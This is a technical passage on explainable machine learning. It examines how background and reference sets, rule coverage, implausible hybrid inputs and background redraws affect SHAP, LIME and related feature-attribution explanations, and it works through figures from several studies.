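If the target's $x_1$ is 0.03, FD-Trees use the second row of the table. The explanation is simple and matches the formula that produced the prediction, but it attributes nothing to $x_1$, even though $x_1$ determined which formula applied. The reader therefore needs the region's description as well as the attributions.

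If the target's $x_1$ is 0.01, the prediction is still 0.6, but FD-Trees use the third row because the learned split is slightly off. Almost all the reference rows then follow the other formula. Laberge and colleagues warn that regional attributions can jump at a split and that users should not mistake this for a jump in the model.

In tests on six real datasets with 60 models, FD-Trees reduced disagreement between explainers more than random splits or ordinary regression trees did. The comparison with regression trees is important because they group rows with similar predictions. Attributions shrink when the reference rows have similar predictions, and smaller attributions automatically differ less between explainers. The regression trees gave the smallest attributions but not the least disagreement.

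For models that predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, the first split often separated married people from unmarried ones. When people were compared only with their own group, age had a negative attribution for older married people and a positive one for older unmarried people. A reviewer can learn about age from this, but would need a background that includes both groups to learn whether the model uses marital status.

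The regions also depend on the rows used to find them. Computing the splits requires comparing every row with every other, so Laberge and colleagues used 600 rows at a time. They repeated the procedure ten times with new rows and measured how similarly the resulting trees grouped the data. The first split was very stable on the income data and on a bicycle rental dataset, but needed larger samples to become stable on the other four datasets. The bicycle trees all split first on whether it was a working day, then differed in their later splits.

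This redraw check tests the regions and cannot replace a redraw check on the explanation, because two trees may group nearly all the rows the same way but put the target in different regions.

### Agreement between explainers does not settle the reference set

*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a second source of disagreement, the choice between interventional and conditional values. In its example, $x_3$ is either −1 or 1, and $x_4$ tends to follow it. Splitting the data on $x_3$ makes $x_3$ constant within each region, so $x_4$ gives no further information about it and the interventional and conditional values are equal. With enough such splits, an analyst may not have to choose between the two kinds of value.

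GRANITE can search for regions that reduce either source of disagreement. On bicycle rental data with three types of model, one split left 21% to 42% of the original disagreement, and three levels of splits (up to eight regions) left 2% to 16%. The researchers measured this on data they had not used to find the regions, so the improvement is not just overfitting. However, the detailed figures come from a single dataset, where a few sharp differences, such as working days versus weekends, explain much of the disagreement. Herbinger and colleagues say effects that change smoothly may need many regions, which makes the explanation harder to read.

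GRANITE used 1,000 rows to find its regions and allowed regions as small as 20 rows. Eight equal regions would have 125 rows each. The analyst can and should add rows to a region after finding it, because 100 reference rows gave very noisy attributions in Merrick and Taly's bicycle example.

Explainers can agree within a region even if it is the wrong comparison group. For example, all these explainers agree on a credit score that depends only on income, but an applicant's income gets +20 when compared with all applicants and −20 when compared with approved ones. FD-Trees and GRANITE make an explanation depend less on the choice of explainer, but the region they select is a new reference population, which may not suit the question.

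Laberge and Ahmad's *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* keeps the reference set unchanged and instead combines features that interact, explaining each group as a unit. In the switching model above, this would put $x_0$, $x_1$ and $x_2$ in one group with an attribution of 0.6. The explainers would agree, but the explanation would not distinguish between the three features.

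### Regions of similar importance

*Regional Explanations*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, introduces a method called R-LOCO, which groups cases by which features matter for them. It has four steps:

1. It trains one model with all the features and one model without each feature.
2. For every row, it records how much worse the prediction gets when each feature is left out. These numbers are the row's importance scores.
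3. It clusters rows that have similar importance scores, even if their feature values differ.
4. It assigns the target to the cluster whose rows have the most similar feature values, and reports that cluster's average importance scores as the explanation.

R-LOCO gives every target in a cluster the same explanation. Its scores measure how much a feature helps the prediction, but not whether the feature raised or lowered it. R-LOCO needs only a table of inputs and outputs, so an analyst can use it without querying the model. But the scores then describe the newly trained models, which may use the features differently from the original.

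The main experiment used three simulated models that switch between formulas, so the researchers knew which features each prediction used. In the simplest, the model returns $x_1 + x_2$ if $x_6 \le 0$ and $x_3 + x_4$ otherwise. The table shows what share of the features actually used (leaving out those that control the switch) each method ranked at the top:

| Method | Linear formulas | Curved formulas | Formulas with interactions |
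|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO with the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| SHAP | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The experiment in *Regional Explanations* seems to support a narrower conclusion than the paper's claim that SHAP and LIME fail even under ideal conditions. SHAP's background came from the whole population, and about half of those rows followed the other formula. With a background of rows on the target's side of the switch, SHAP would give exactly zero to the unused features in the linear case, as it did in the FD-Trees example. The experiment is strong evidence for using a regional reference set to identify which features the active formula uses, but weaker evidence that R-LOCO's scores are better than SHAP values computed against the same region.

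The paper also compared R-LOCO with FD-Trees on two real datasets by setting the highest-ranked features to zero and measuring how much the model's error grew. R-LOCO did better on the diabetes data. On California house prices, R-LOCO did better for the three highest-ranked features, and FD-Trees did slightly better after that. Like all deletion scores, this test has the weakness that it relies on a baseline itself, in this case zero.

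R-LOCO's explanations depend on its clusters, and a cluster's scores shift in proportion to the share of its rows that belong in another region. In the linear case, $x_1$ has an average importance of 0.33 where the model uses it and 0 elsewhere. If 10% of a cluster's rows come from the wrong side of the switch, the score of $x_1$ falls to 0.30, and that of the unused $x_3$ rises from 0 to 0.03. Changing the number of clusters from 2 to 20 hardly affected accuracy in this case. But these results are averages over many targets, so they do not show how much one person's explanation would change with new data.

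The clustering can also miss a switch. If the model returns $x_2$ when $x_1$ is positive and $-x_2$ when it is negative, both features have an importance of $x_2^2$ on either side. R-LOCO then cannot separate the two sides, although $x_2$ has opposite effects on them. The paper suggests adding signed scores to the clustering, which does separate them.

As printed, the rule for assigning a target to a cluster adds up the distances from the target to all the rows in each cluster and picks the cluster with the smallest sum. This favours clusters with few rows, so an implementation should use the average distance instead.

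### How much of the data a rule covers

Some explanations consist of a rule, such as "applicants with an income above 40 thousand pass". Researchers call the share of cases to which a rule applies its coverage. This *rule coverage* is different from the coverage of a reference set, but it also depends on a chosen population. Suppose incomes are normally distributed in two populations. Among all applicants, the mean is 40 thousand and the standard deviation is 15 thousand. Among approved applicants, the mean is 60 thousand and the standard deviation is 10 thousand. The rule then covers 50% of all applicants but 98% of approved ones.

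*The Shape of Explanations* (Mullins, 2023) defines rule coverage as a measure over the feature space, which the user has to choose. When no probability distribution is known, the usual substitute for continuous features is volume. But the income rule has no upper limit, so its volume is infinite. A rule for incomes above 80 thousand also has infinite volume, so volume cannot show that the income rule is broader. Mullins recommends then using only rules with limits on every unbounded feature, although this makes the rules longer.

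*Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) presents an algorithm for explanations like LIME's, which approximate the model with a simpler one. The algorithm looks for the largest box around the target in which the simple model nearly always matches the original. With the paper's settings, it guarantees with 99% confidence that the two match in at least 99% of the box. The search is bounded by the smallest and largest values of each feature in the data, so one extreme row can make the box much larger.

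The guarantee applies to points spread evenly through the box, but real cases may be distributed very differently. If two features are strongly correlated, real cases may occupy a thin strip of the box, and the simple model could fail throughout that strip while matching the original almost everywhere else. In the experiments, the match was usually around 99.99%, well above the guarantee, but with many features, real cases may occupy even less of the box than the remaining 0.01%.

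Havasi and colleagues also measured how much of the target's cluster each box contained, using simulated data in which they knew each target's cluster. With a linear approximation, the average share fell from 82% for two features to 53% for ten. An analyst who reports such a box should therefore give the share of the reference population inside it and check how well the simple model matches the original on those rows.

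## Checking that the reference points cover plausible feature values

A reference set can fail to cover plausible feature values in two opposite ways. It can vary too little, so the explainer never runs the model with other values of a feature. It can also contain real, varied cases and still produce hybrid inputs that resemble no real case. The two problems need different checks, and fixing one can cause the other.

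### Features that do not vary

For the product model $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$ with target $(2,1)$ and the single background row $(2,0)$, the attributions are $(0,2)$. The row has the target's value of $x_1$, so switching $x_1$ changes nothing, while switching $x_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the prediction from 0 to 2. With the row $(0,0)$ instead, the attributions are $(1,1)$. The model does use $x_1$, which doubles the effect of $x_2$ here. Its attribution is zero only because the background row has the same value of $x_1$ as the target.

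If every background row has the same value for a feature as the target, that feature's SHAP value is exactly zero in any model. Sex had a SHAP value of zero for this reason in the earlier comparison of a 67-year-old man with other older men.

A milder version of the problem is harder to notice. Because rows that match the target on a feature add nothing to its attribution,

$$\phi_i = q_i \times \bar\phi_i^{\,\text{differ}},$$

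where $q_i$ is the share of background rows that differ from the target on feature $i$, and $\bar\phi_i^{\,\text{differ}}$ is the average per-row attribution among those rows. If only three rows out of 100 differ, the attribution depends entirely on those three, however large the background set looks.

### Real rows, impossible combinations

A hybrid input can be impossible even when both of the cases it combines are real. *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2019) mentions a graduation date before the birth date, a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic one, and coordinates that place a house in a body of water. The model's training data contained few or no such cases, so its predictions for them are unreliable.

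In a loan example from *RelShap*, the data include each applicant's age and a life stage determined by that age. For a rejected applicant aged 35, some of SHAP's hybrid inputs combined her age with the life stage "older". Life stage received the largest attribution, +0.23. When the researchers allowed only life stages that fit the age, life stage's attribution fell to zero and age ranked first. They calculated both explanations exactly, so sampling noise did not cause the change.

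They then built a model whose predictions for possible cases depend only on whether age is above 50. For impossible combinations, it adds a number that depends on life stage. Changing the size of that number leaves the prediction for every real applicant the same, but it changed the SHAP explanations, which increasingly ranked life stage above age. The table shows how many of the coalitions that each method evaluated broke the rule linking the two features:

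| Method | Coalitions that broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary SHAP | 31.8% |
| ManifoldShap, which tries to exclude unrealistic inputs with a classifier | 5.1% |
| Conditional SHAP | 4.8% |
| RelShap, which enforces the rule | 0% |

With two features, two of the four coalitions reproduce real rows, so the share could not have exceeded 50%. The test favours RelShap because the researchers designed the model to behave abnormally exactly where RelShap never queries it. But it shows that an explanation can depend on model behaviour that affects no real prediction.

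El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026) prove in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* that if two models respond identically to every valid input, an explainer that uses only valid inputs will give both the same explanation.

Impossible hybrids do no harm when the model is additive, but they matter when features interact in the model, especially if its predictions for impossible inputs are extreme. How clear an explanation seems doesn't indicate whether its inputs were realistic. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a version of Shapley values that draws every absent feature separately, which makes unrealistic inputs more common.

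### Four checks, in order

The checks start with the reference set alone, then bring in the target, and finally examine the hybrid inputs:

| Check | What to compute | A bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the population | Each feature's range, quantiles and category shares in the reference set and in the population | A category, or the top few per cent of a feature, is missing |
| Rows around the target | How many reference rows are close to the target, and how many differ from it on each feature | No close rows, or only a handful that differ |
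| Dependent pairs | Scatterplots and logical rules, applied to real rows and to hybrid inputs | Hybrids land in empty areas or break rules |
| Realism of hybrids | The share of hybrids with no similar real row, and the same share for real rows held out of the data | A much larger share for hybrids |

A random sample of $K$ reference rows may not match the population, because it misses a category with population share $r$ with probability $(1-r)^K$. If 1% of applicants have been bankrupt, a sample of 100 rows contains none of them 37% of the time. Reducing that risk to 5% takes about 300 rows, or about $3/r$ in general.

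How much a missing category matters depends on the explanation method and the model. Suppose an additive score deducts 60 points for a bankruptcy, and 1% of the population has one. An applicant without a bankruptcy gets +0.6 for this feature against the whole population and 0 against a sample with no bankruptcies, a difference of only 0.6 points. A rare row can matter much more if it has extreme values and the model has interactions. For example, the single row $(0,300)$ changed the product model's attributions from $(1,1)$ to $(4,-2)$. In RbX, leaving out one kind of case can turn a finite escape distance into an infinite one.

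To count the rows close to the target, the analyst needs to define "close" for continuous features. In their housing example, Mase and colleagues count two values as similar if they differ by less than a tenth of the distance between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. With many features, few rows are close on all of them at once, so the analyst should compare the target's count with the counts for other real cases. If typical cases have 40 close rows and the target has none, the target is unusual for this population, and its hybrids will probably be unusual too.

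The number of reference rows that differ from the explained input on a feature is quick to calculate and should accompany any attribution near zero. If no rows differ, a zero results only from the reference set, so it isn't evidence about the model as it would be with 80 differing rows.

In the Boston housing data used by Mase and colleagues, some neighbourhoods have high crime and others have much of their land zoned for large lots, but none of the 506 has both. The correlation between features that depend on each other in this way may be modest, but a scatterplot shows the empty corner. Plotting the hybrids over the real rows shows whether any fall in that corner.

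Logical rules catch implausible feature values that plots miss. For network traffic, El-Mahmoud and colleagues list rules such as these: a maximum must be at least the mean, the mean must be at least the minimum, a stored range must equal the maximum minus the minimum, and flags specific to one protocol must be zero for all others. A category stored as several yes-or-no columns must follow a permitted pattern, usually a single "yes".

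RelShap's software searches the data for rules in which one or two features determine another. For example, it groups rows by age and accepts the rule that age determines life stage if every group contains only one life stage. An analyst should review these rules before using them. If every applicant has a different income, each group contains one row, so income appears to determine every other feature. The RelShap paper also warns that small datasets can produce false rules.

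El-Mahmoud and colleagues define *leakage probability* as the chance that at least one input in an explanation breaks a rule. This standard is strict, because even if only one hybrid in a thousand breaks a rule, an explanation with 1,000 independently drawn hybrids has a 63% chance of including one that does, and an explanation with 100,000 is almost certain to. The share of hybrids that break a rule is more useful for judging how serious the problem is.

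An input can satisfy every known rule and still be unlike any real case. To estimate how often this happens, the analyst can generate a few thousand hybrids. Each hybrid keeps the target's values for a random number of features (at least one, but not all) and takes the rest from a random background row. The analyst then counts how many hybrids have no real row similar to them on every feature.

That count needs a comparison, because some real cases also have no close match. Mase and colleagues compared artificial rows with real rows that they had held out of the data:

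| Data | Held-out real rows with a match | Artificial rows with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Titanic passengers, 6 features | 90–96% | 86% |
| Boston housing, 13 features | over 90% | about 13% |

The gap is small for the Titanic data and very large for the housing data. The artificial rows were made by drawing each feature separately, so they were probably less realistic than SHAP's hybrids, which combine only two real cases. The figures also depend on the distance threshold for counting two values as a match, which is 0.2 here. A stricter threshold would lower both columns.

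On the real datasets in the RelShap study, an average of 64% to 74% of coalitions broke at least one rule when the researchers counted only rules in which some features determine others. On datasets without other kinds of constraint, adding rules recovered from the original database tables raised the average to between 82% and 93%. These figures are comparable only when the list of rules is the same, because adding rules can raise the percentage but not lower it. The researchers also chose or prepared datasets with this kind of structure, so an ordinary table may have fewer violations.

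The explanations changed less than one might expect from these shares. Enforcing the first group of rules changed the top three features by an average Jaccard distance of 0.45, where 0 means all three features stayed the same and 0.5 means two of them did. This was only 0.06 above the study's benchmark for random changes in a ranking. Adding rules about permitted values and combinations raised the distance to 0.57, which was 0.17 above the benchmark.

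### The density-ratio test

An appendix by Lemhadri and colleagues describes a way to measure how plausible any input is, without a list of rules. It has four steps:

1. Draw a box around the context points and scatter artificial points evenly through it.
2. Train a classifier to distinguish the real context points from the artificial ones.
3. Convert the classifier's output into a ratio of densities.
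4. Choose a threshold $\beta$ and treat inputs with a lower ratio as implausible.

The conversion uses Bayes' rule. With $n$ real points and $m$ artificial ones, an input to which the classifier gives a probability $p$ of being real has the ratio

$$\hat r(x) = \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)}.$$

A ratio of 1 means that real cases are as common around $x$ as they would be if spread evenly through the box. A ratio of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of 13% when there are equal numbers of real and artificial points, but only 1.5% when there are ten times as many artificial points. The analyst should therefore apply the threshold to the ratio rather than to the probability.

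Lemhadri and colleagues tried this on the Boston data, with a model that uses the crime rate and the number of rooms per home to predict whether a neighbourhood's median home value is below \$20,000. Raising the target's crime rate far enough would take it out of the region of similar predictions, but the data contain no neighbourhoods with both large homes and crime that high. With any threshold above about 0.15, the path leaves the plausible region before it reaches the boundary of the region of similar predictions, so RbX sets the upward escape distance for crime to infinity.

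This correction is sensible, but it makes the importance of crime depend on a threshold, and the appendix doesn't explain how to choose it. One option is to set the threshold so that, for example, 95% of held-out real cases pass. The ratio also depends on the size of the box. If one extreme row doubles the box's width along a feature, the artificial points become half as dense and every ratio doubles. The path that failed at thresholds above 0.15 would then fail only above 0.30.

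The analyst should also label an infinite escape distance with its cause. It could already come from either the model or the context points, and now it can also mean that the path crosses implausible values.

The same ratio can score the hybrid rows that SHAP creates. But with many features, nearly all evenly scattered points land far from the data, so the classifier learns little about where plausible cases end. A better test then is to train the classifier to distinguish real rows from the hybrids, as Ghalebikesabi and colleagues did.

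### Shrinking a reference set without losing its tails

A full table may pass the first check and a shortened version of it may fail. Cluster centres are especially likely to lose extreme values because each centre is an average. A cluster of applicants with incomes of 60, 70, 80 and 150 thousand has its centre at 90, so the highest income in the reference set falls from 150 to 90 thousand. If each centre counts in proportion to its cluster's size, the averages stay correct but the spread shrinks:

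$$\text{variance of the centres} = \text{variance of the data} - \text{average variance within clusters}.$$

For a model that returns $x^2$, the average background prediction falls by the within-cluster variance, and the target's attribution rises by the same amount. In RbX, a smaller spread also changes how distances are scaled and may leave no far points.

A random sample has no such bias on average, but any one sample can miss the tails. *Distribution compression* chooses real rows that together represent the full table better than a random sample of the same size. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel thinning, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data into two balanced halves and keeps one, then swaps individual rows to match the full table more closely.

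To measure the match, the algorithm uses the *maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD. This relies on a kernel $k$, which is 1 for identical rows and falls towards 0 as rows get further apart. For full-table rows $x$ and selected rows $z$,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(x,x')} - 2\,\overline{k(x,z)} + \overline{k(z,z')},$$

where each bar is an average over all pairs. The middle term rewards selected rows for being close to the data, and the last term penalises them for being close to one another. Together they favour a selection that is spread out in the same way as the full table.

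Baniecki and colleagues prove that replacing the full table with a smaller background changes a coalition's value by at most the model's largest absolute prediction times the MMD. The proof assumes the features lie in a space with a volume of at most 1, for example because each has been scaled to between 0 and 1. The bound is a worst case, so the experiments are more informative. On five datasets, SHAP values from compressed backgrounds were 21% to 45% closer to those from the full data than SHAP values from random samples of the same size. Compressing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. Choosing a typical real row from each cluster did not consistently improve the match with the data.

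Compression preserves the broad shape of the data better than it preserves small groups. The researchers set the kernel's width to $\sqrt{2d}$ for $d$ features, which is about the typical distance between two rows when the features are independent and standardised. A kernel that wide responds weakly to a small, isolated group. Also, each of 128 rows represents 0.8% of the background, so a category with a share of 0.3% either disappears or gets more than twice its proper weight.

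Categorical features cause a further problem because the kernel needs numerical distances. In part of their experiments, Baniecki and colleagues replaced each category with a number based on its average outcome. Two very different categories with the same average outcome then get the same number. Baniecki and colleagues also suggest compressing on the numerical features alone, but then how well each category is represented is left to chance. An analyst who needs a rare group among the reference points can add its rows after compression and give them weights that match the group's share of the population.

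None of this makes the hybrids more realistic. A good compressed background reproduces the full-data explanation, including whatever that explanation owes to impossible inputs.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What the explanation uses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cohort Shapley | Predictions for observed rows only | Small cohorts, and credit to unused features |
| Conditional sampling | Values estimated to fit the known ones | Estimation error, and credit to unused features |
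| Enforcing rules | Hybrids that satisfy known rules | Covers only known rules, and can credit unused features |
| Switching dependent features together | Hybrids that keep each group intact | One attribution for the whole group |
| Restricting the reference set | Hybrids made with similar rows | Attributions shrink, and the question changes |

*Cohort Shapley*, the method that Mase and colleagues introduced, creates no artificial inputs. For each coalition $S$, it finds the cohort $C_S$ of real cases that are similar to the target on every feature in $S$, and averages the model's predictions for them:

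$$v(S) = \frac{1}{|C_S|}\sum_{j\in C_S} f\left(x^{(j)}\right).$$

The usual Shapley formula then divides the difference in average prediction between the target's cohort and the whole dataset among the features. A feature gets a large attribution if restricting the data to cases similar to the target on that feature changes the average prediction a lot.

Mase and colleagues compared cohort Shapley with ordinary Shapley values for one Boston neighbourhood, using the average row as the baseline. The model predicted 28.4 for the neighbourhood and 13.4 for the baseline. Crime had the largest attribution in ordinary Shapley but one of the smallest in cohort Shapley. They traced this to a hybrid far from any real neighbourhood, for which the model predicted 14.2. The contrast would probably be weaker with a background of real rows, because an average row is often unrealistic itself.

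A drawback of cohort Shapley is that it can give large values to features the model hardly uses. For example, the share of land zoned for large lots had an ordinary attribution of zero, but it ranked among the top three features in cohort Shapley because it is related to features that the model did use. Like other conditional values, cohort Shapley values can help investigate indirect discrimination, but Mase and colleagues caution that a large value for a protected feature does not prove discrimination.

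Cohorts also shrink quickly as similarity is required on more features. If a fifth of 506 rows are similar to the target on each feature, and the features are independent, about 101 rows are similar on one feature, 20 on two, 4 on three and fewer than one on four. Dependence between features makes real cohorts larger, but with 13 features many will still contain little more than the target. However, the method needs only one prediction per row. It took 1,411 seconds for all 506 neighbourhoods, compared with 20,995 for ordinary Shapley values with every row as background.

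Conditional sampling instead estimates the absent features, or the prediction, from the known features. With ten features, this requires 1,022 conditional expectations, one for each coalition except the empty and full ones. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes conditional Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) uses TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables that does not need retraining for each coalition. TabPFN gave the best results in most of the tests, and in the rest it was only marginally worse than the best method, at a fraction of the runtime. This weakens the objection that conditional values are impractical, but they still give credit to features that the model does not use.

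Enforcing rules avoids estimating a distribution, but it can have the same side effect of giving credit to a feature the model does not use. In an example based on RelShap's appendix, $x_1$ is a whole number from 1 to 8, and $x_2$ is half of $x_1$, rounded up. Suppose the model returns $10x_2$ and does not use $x_1$. For the target $(8,4)$, ordinary SHAP gives $(0,15)$. RelShap gives $(7.5,7.5)$, because fixing $x_1$ also fixes $x_2$. RelShap's hybrids are all possible, but a reader could conclude that the model uses $x_1$.

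El-Mahmoud and colleagues repair rule-breaking inputs before running the model. When they did this for LIME and also changed how it draws its points, a faithfulness score changed sign in five of 12 comparisons. The experiment does not show how much of this came from the repair. For SHAP, they repaired the hybrids only in the version that works with any model. Their versions for trees and neural networks used a chosen background without repairs.

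When only a few features depend on each other, switching them together is often simplest. If a hybrid's birth date and graduation date always come from the same person, they cannot be in the wrong order. The explanation then has one attribution for both dates, which is usually enough for the person receiving it.

Restricting the reference set can bring back the problem of missing variation. In the loan example, comparing the 35-year-old only with other applicants in the "middle" life stage removes every conflict between age and life stage. But it also sets the attribution of life stage to exactly zero and compares the applicant with people of a similar age instead of with all applicants. The narrower comparison may suit the question, but the analyst should not present it as a technical correction.

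For LIME, drawing points between the target and nearby rows, as Anwar and colleagues do, does not guarantee realistic combinations of feature values. For example, a point halfway between a high-crime neighbourhood and one zoned for large lots has moderate crime and moderate large-lot zoning, and the data may contain no neighbourhoods like that.

The remaining option is to withhold the attributions. To help decide when to do this, Mase and colleagues split each attribution into the parts that come from realistic and unrealistic inputs. When they compared one Titanic passenger with all the others, the top two features were sex and passenger class, and this ranking is safe to report because the unrealistic part was too small to change it, even if moved to other features. If moving the unrealistic part could change the main reasons for a decision, and no remedy suits the question, the analyst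 should say that the data do not support a ranking of the features.

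## Measuring how much the explanation changes when the background is redrawn

A background set can cover the plausible feature values well and still give a noisy explanation, because another sample from the same population would contain different rows. The redraw check measures this noise in four steps:

1. Fix the model, the target point, the explainer's settings and every random seed except the one that selects the background rows.
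2. Draw several background sets of equal size from the table that represents the reference population.
3. Explain the target point against each set.
4. Compare the explanations with one another.

Two defaults in the shap library can spoil the check. According to SHAP's documentation, `shap.utils.sample` returns 100 rows and uses the random seed 0 unless the user changes these settings. Five calls with the defaults therefore return the same 100 rows, and the explanations agree perfectly only because the background never changed. `shap.maskers.Independent` also limits the background to 100 rows by default, so an analyst who draws five sets of 1,000 rows without raising the limit measures how much the explanations vary with 100-row backgrounds.

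The size of the table also affects how much the explanation changes between draws. Two draws of 400 rows from a table of 800 share about half their rows, so their explanations agree more closely than those from two independent samples of the population would.

Five draws are enough to reveal severe noise but not occasional changes. If a feature drops out of the top three in one draw out of ten, there is a 59% chance that it won't drop out in any of five draws, and a 12% chance that it won't in any of twenty.

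The same steps work for LIME and RbX, with new reference rows or context points in each draw. Repeating the draws is especially important for RbX because its escape distances depend on the nearest boundary points rather than on an average, so no simple formula predicts their noise. The analyst should also count how often each distance is infinite.

### Three measures of disagreement

The simplest way to compare two explanations $\phi$ and $\phi'$ is the Euclidean distance between their attributions:

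$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\phi_i - \phi'_i)^2}.$$

People who receive an explanation often see only a short list of the main features, so a second measure compares those lists. Let $T$ and $T'$ be the sets of the $k$ features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign. The top-$k$ Jaccard distance is

$$D_{\text{Jac}} = 1 - \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|}.$$

If one run's top three features are A, B and C and another's are A, B and D, the lists share two of the four features that appear in either, so the distance is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. For lists of three features, the distance can only be 0, 0.5, 0.8 or 1, which correspond to zero, one, two or three replaced features.

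*Rank-biased overlap*, or RBO, also takes account of the order and gives the top of the list the most weight. In the version that Hwang and colleagues use,

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\,\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \frac{1}{d},$$

where $A_\ell$ is the share of features that the first $\ell$ places of the two rankings have in common. RBO is 1 for identical rankings, so $1 - \text{RBO}$ serves as a distance.

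Suppose a model has four features, and the first run gives A 0.20, B 0.12, C 0.060 and D 0.055. The table shows how each measure responds to three possible changes in the second run:

| Change in the second run | Euclidean distance | Top-3 Jaccard distance | 1 − RBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and D swap values | 0.007 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| A and B swap values | 0.113 | 0 | 0.25 |
| C becomes −0.060 | 0.120 | 0 | 0 |

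The first change hardly affects the Euclidean distance, although the applicant would receive a different third reason. The second change replaces the main reason but does not affect the Jaccard distance. The third change affects neither ranking measure, because a feature can keep its place in the list when it switches from raising the prediction to lowering it. The analyst should therefore count sign changes as well.

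### How many background rows an explanation needs

For SHAP, a single background set already contains an estimate of its own noise. Since the SHAP value is the average of the per-row attributions, the usual formula for the standard error of an average applies:

$$\text{standard error of } \phi_i = \frac{s_i}{\sqrt{K}},$$

where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s per-row attributions and $K$ is the number of rows. Merrick and Taly calculated the intervals in their bicycle example this way, as the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The wide interval for the hour of the day with 100 rows implies a standard deviation of about 130 rentals. Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 5 would take about 2,600 rows.

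The spread also helps to interpret an average near zero. In over 60% of the comparisons with a single row, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature. It raised the prediction relative to some rows and lowered it relative to others, so its average was small even though the model used it.

`KernelExplainer` returns only the average of the attributions across background rows. To get the per-row attributions, the analyst can run it once for each row, with that row as the whole background. Together, these runs use no more hybrid inputs than a single run with all the rows.

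Often the important question is whether one feature really ranks above another. Let $g$ be the gap between their average attributions and $s$ the standard deviation of the per-row difference between them. For the gap to be at least two standard errors, the background needs

$$K = \left(\frac{2s}{g}\right)^2$$

rows. With $s = 0.20$, a gap of 0.05 needs 64 rows and a gap of 0.02 needs 400. Halving the gap quadruples the number of rows, so near-ties are expensive to resolve.

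The calculation uses the difference between the two features' attributions in each row because both attributions come from the same rows and their errors may be correlated. Suppose each feature's per-row attributions have a standard deviation of 0.20, and the gap between the two averages is 0.05. If the attributions have a correlation of 0.5, their difference also has a standard deviation of 0.20, and 64 rows are enough. The analyst needs 128 rows if they are uncorrelated and 192 if the correlation is −0.5. When the two averages have opposite signs and the ranking ignores signs, the analyst should reverse the sign of one feature's attributions before subtracting.

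Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, derive nearly the same formula for attributions with independent errors. Their tests also cover a whole list of top features. Confirming which three of ten features belong at the top requires separating each of the three from each of the other seven. That makes 21 pairs, although the closest pair usually determines how many rows are needed. When the closest competitor is the hardest to rule out, their test for a 5% error rate requires a gap of 1.96 standard errors, almost exactly the two used here.

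They also warn against adding samples until a ranking becomes significant, because each new look at the data makes it more likely that noise alone will produce a large gap. With five equally spaced looks, an ordinary test with a 5% error rate would wrongly declare a difference about 14% of the time. A simple precaution is to estimate $s$ and $g$ from a pilot sample, calculate $K$, add a margin of perhaps 10%, draw a fresh background of that size, and accept the result.

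Goldwasser and Hooker applied their tests to 30 cases from each of five datasets, with 50 runs per case. The share of runs that wrongly confirmed a ranking stayed at or below the chosen error rate for every case. But on a German credit dataset, the tests could not confirm even the top feature for more than a quarter of the cases at the 5% level. The noise in these experiments came mainly from sampling coalitions, which the formula for background rows does not cover.

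### What the row calculation leaves out

With more than about ten features, most explainers evaluate only a random sample of the coalitions, so two runs with the same background can differ. A larger background does not fix this. Merrick and Taly give an interval that covers the noise from sampling both the background rows and the feature orders. For each background row, the analyst draws a separate random set of feature orders and uses only those orders to estimate the attribution relative to that row. The standard deviation of these estimates, divided by the square root of the number of rows, then includes both kinds of noise. The method requires an estimator that is correct on average and orders drawn independently of the rows.

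The calculation can also fail when a few rare rows have extreme attributions. In the product model, the single row $(0,300)$ among 99 copies of $(0,0)$ changed the attributions considerably. If 1% of a population has those values, a sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance of including none of them. The per-row attributions are then identical, so their standard deviation is zero and, by the formula, a single row would have been enough.

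Five separate draws of 100 rows would almost certainly expose this problem, since the chance that all of them miss the rare row is below 1%. An analyst who has saved the per-row attributions can also imitate redraws by resampling those rows thousands of times, without running the model again. This quickly estimates how often the top three change, but it can't include rows that the original sample missed.

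### How often the main reasons change

Hwang and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, on four tabular datasets: German Credit, Diabetes, ACS Income (from a US census survey) and Give Me Some Credit, which records serious late payment on loans. They trained five types of model on each dataset and explained every case in a test set five times, with a new background of 100 rows each time, which gives ten pairs of explanations to compare for each case.

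The table gives the results for random backgrounds and the FT-Transformer, a type of neural network that had the highest top-three disagreement rate on every dataset:

| Dataset | Rows | Features | Pairs of runs with different top threes | Pairs of runs with different top features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
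| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

On the first two datasets, most of the changes occurred lower in the list. The feature with the largest average attribution over the five runs ranked first in 96% to 97% of individual runs. On Give Me Some Credit, it ranked first in only 70%, and the top feature varied across the five runs for two thirds of the cases. A lender that sent applicants the main reason from a single run would often have sent a different reason if it had redrawn the background.

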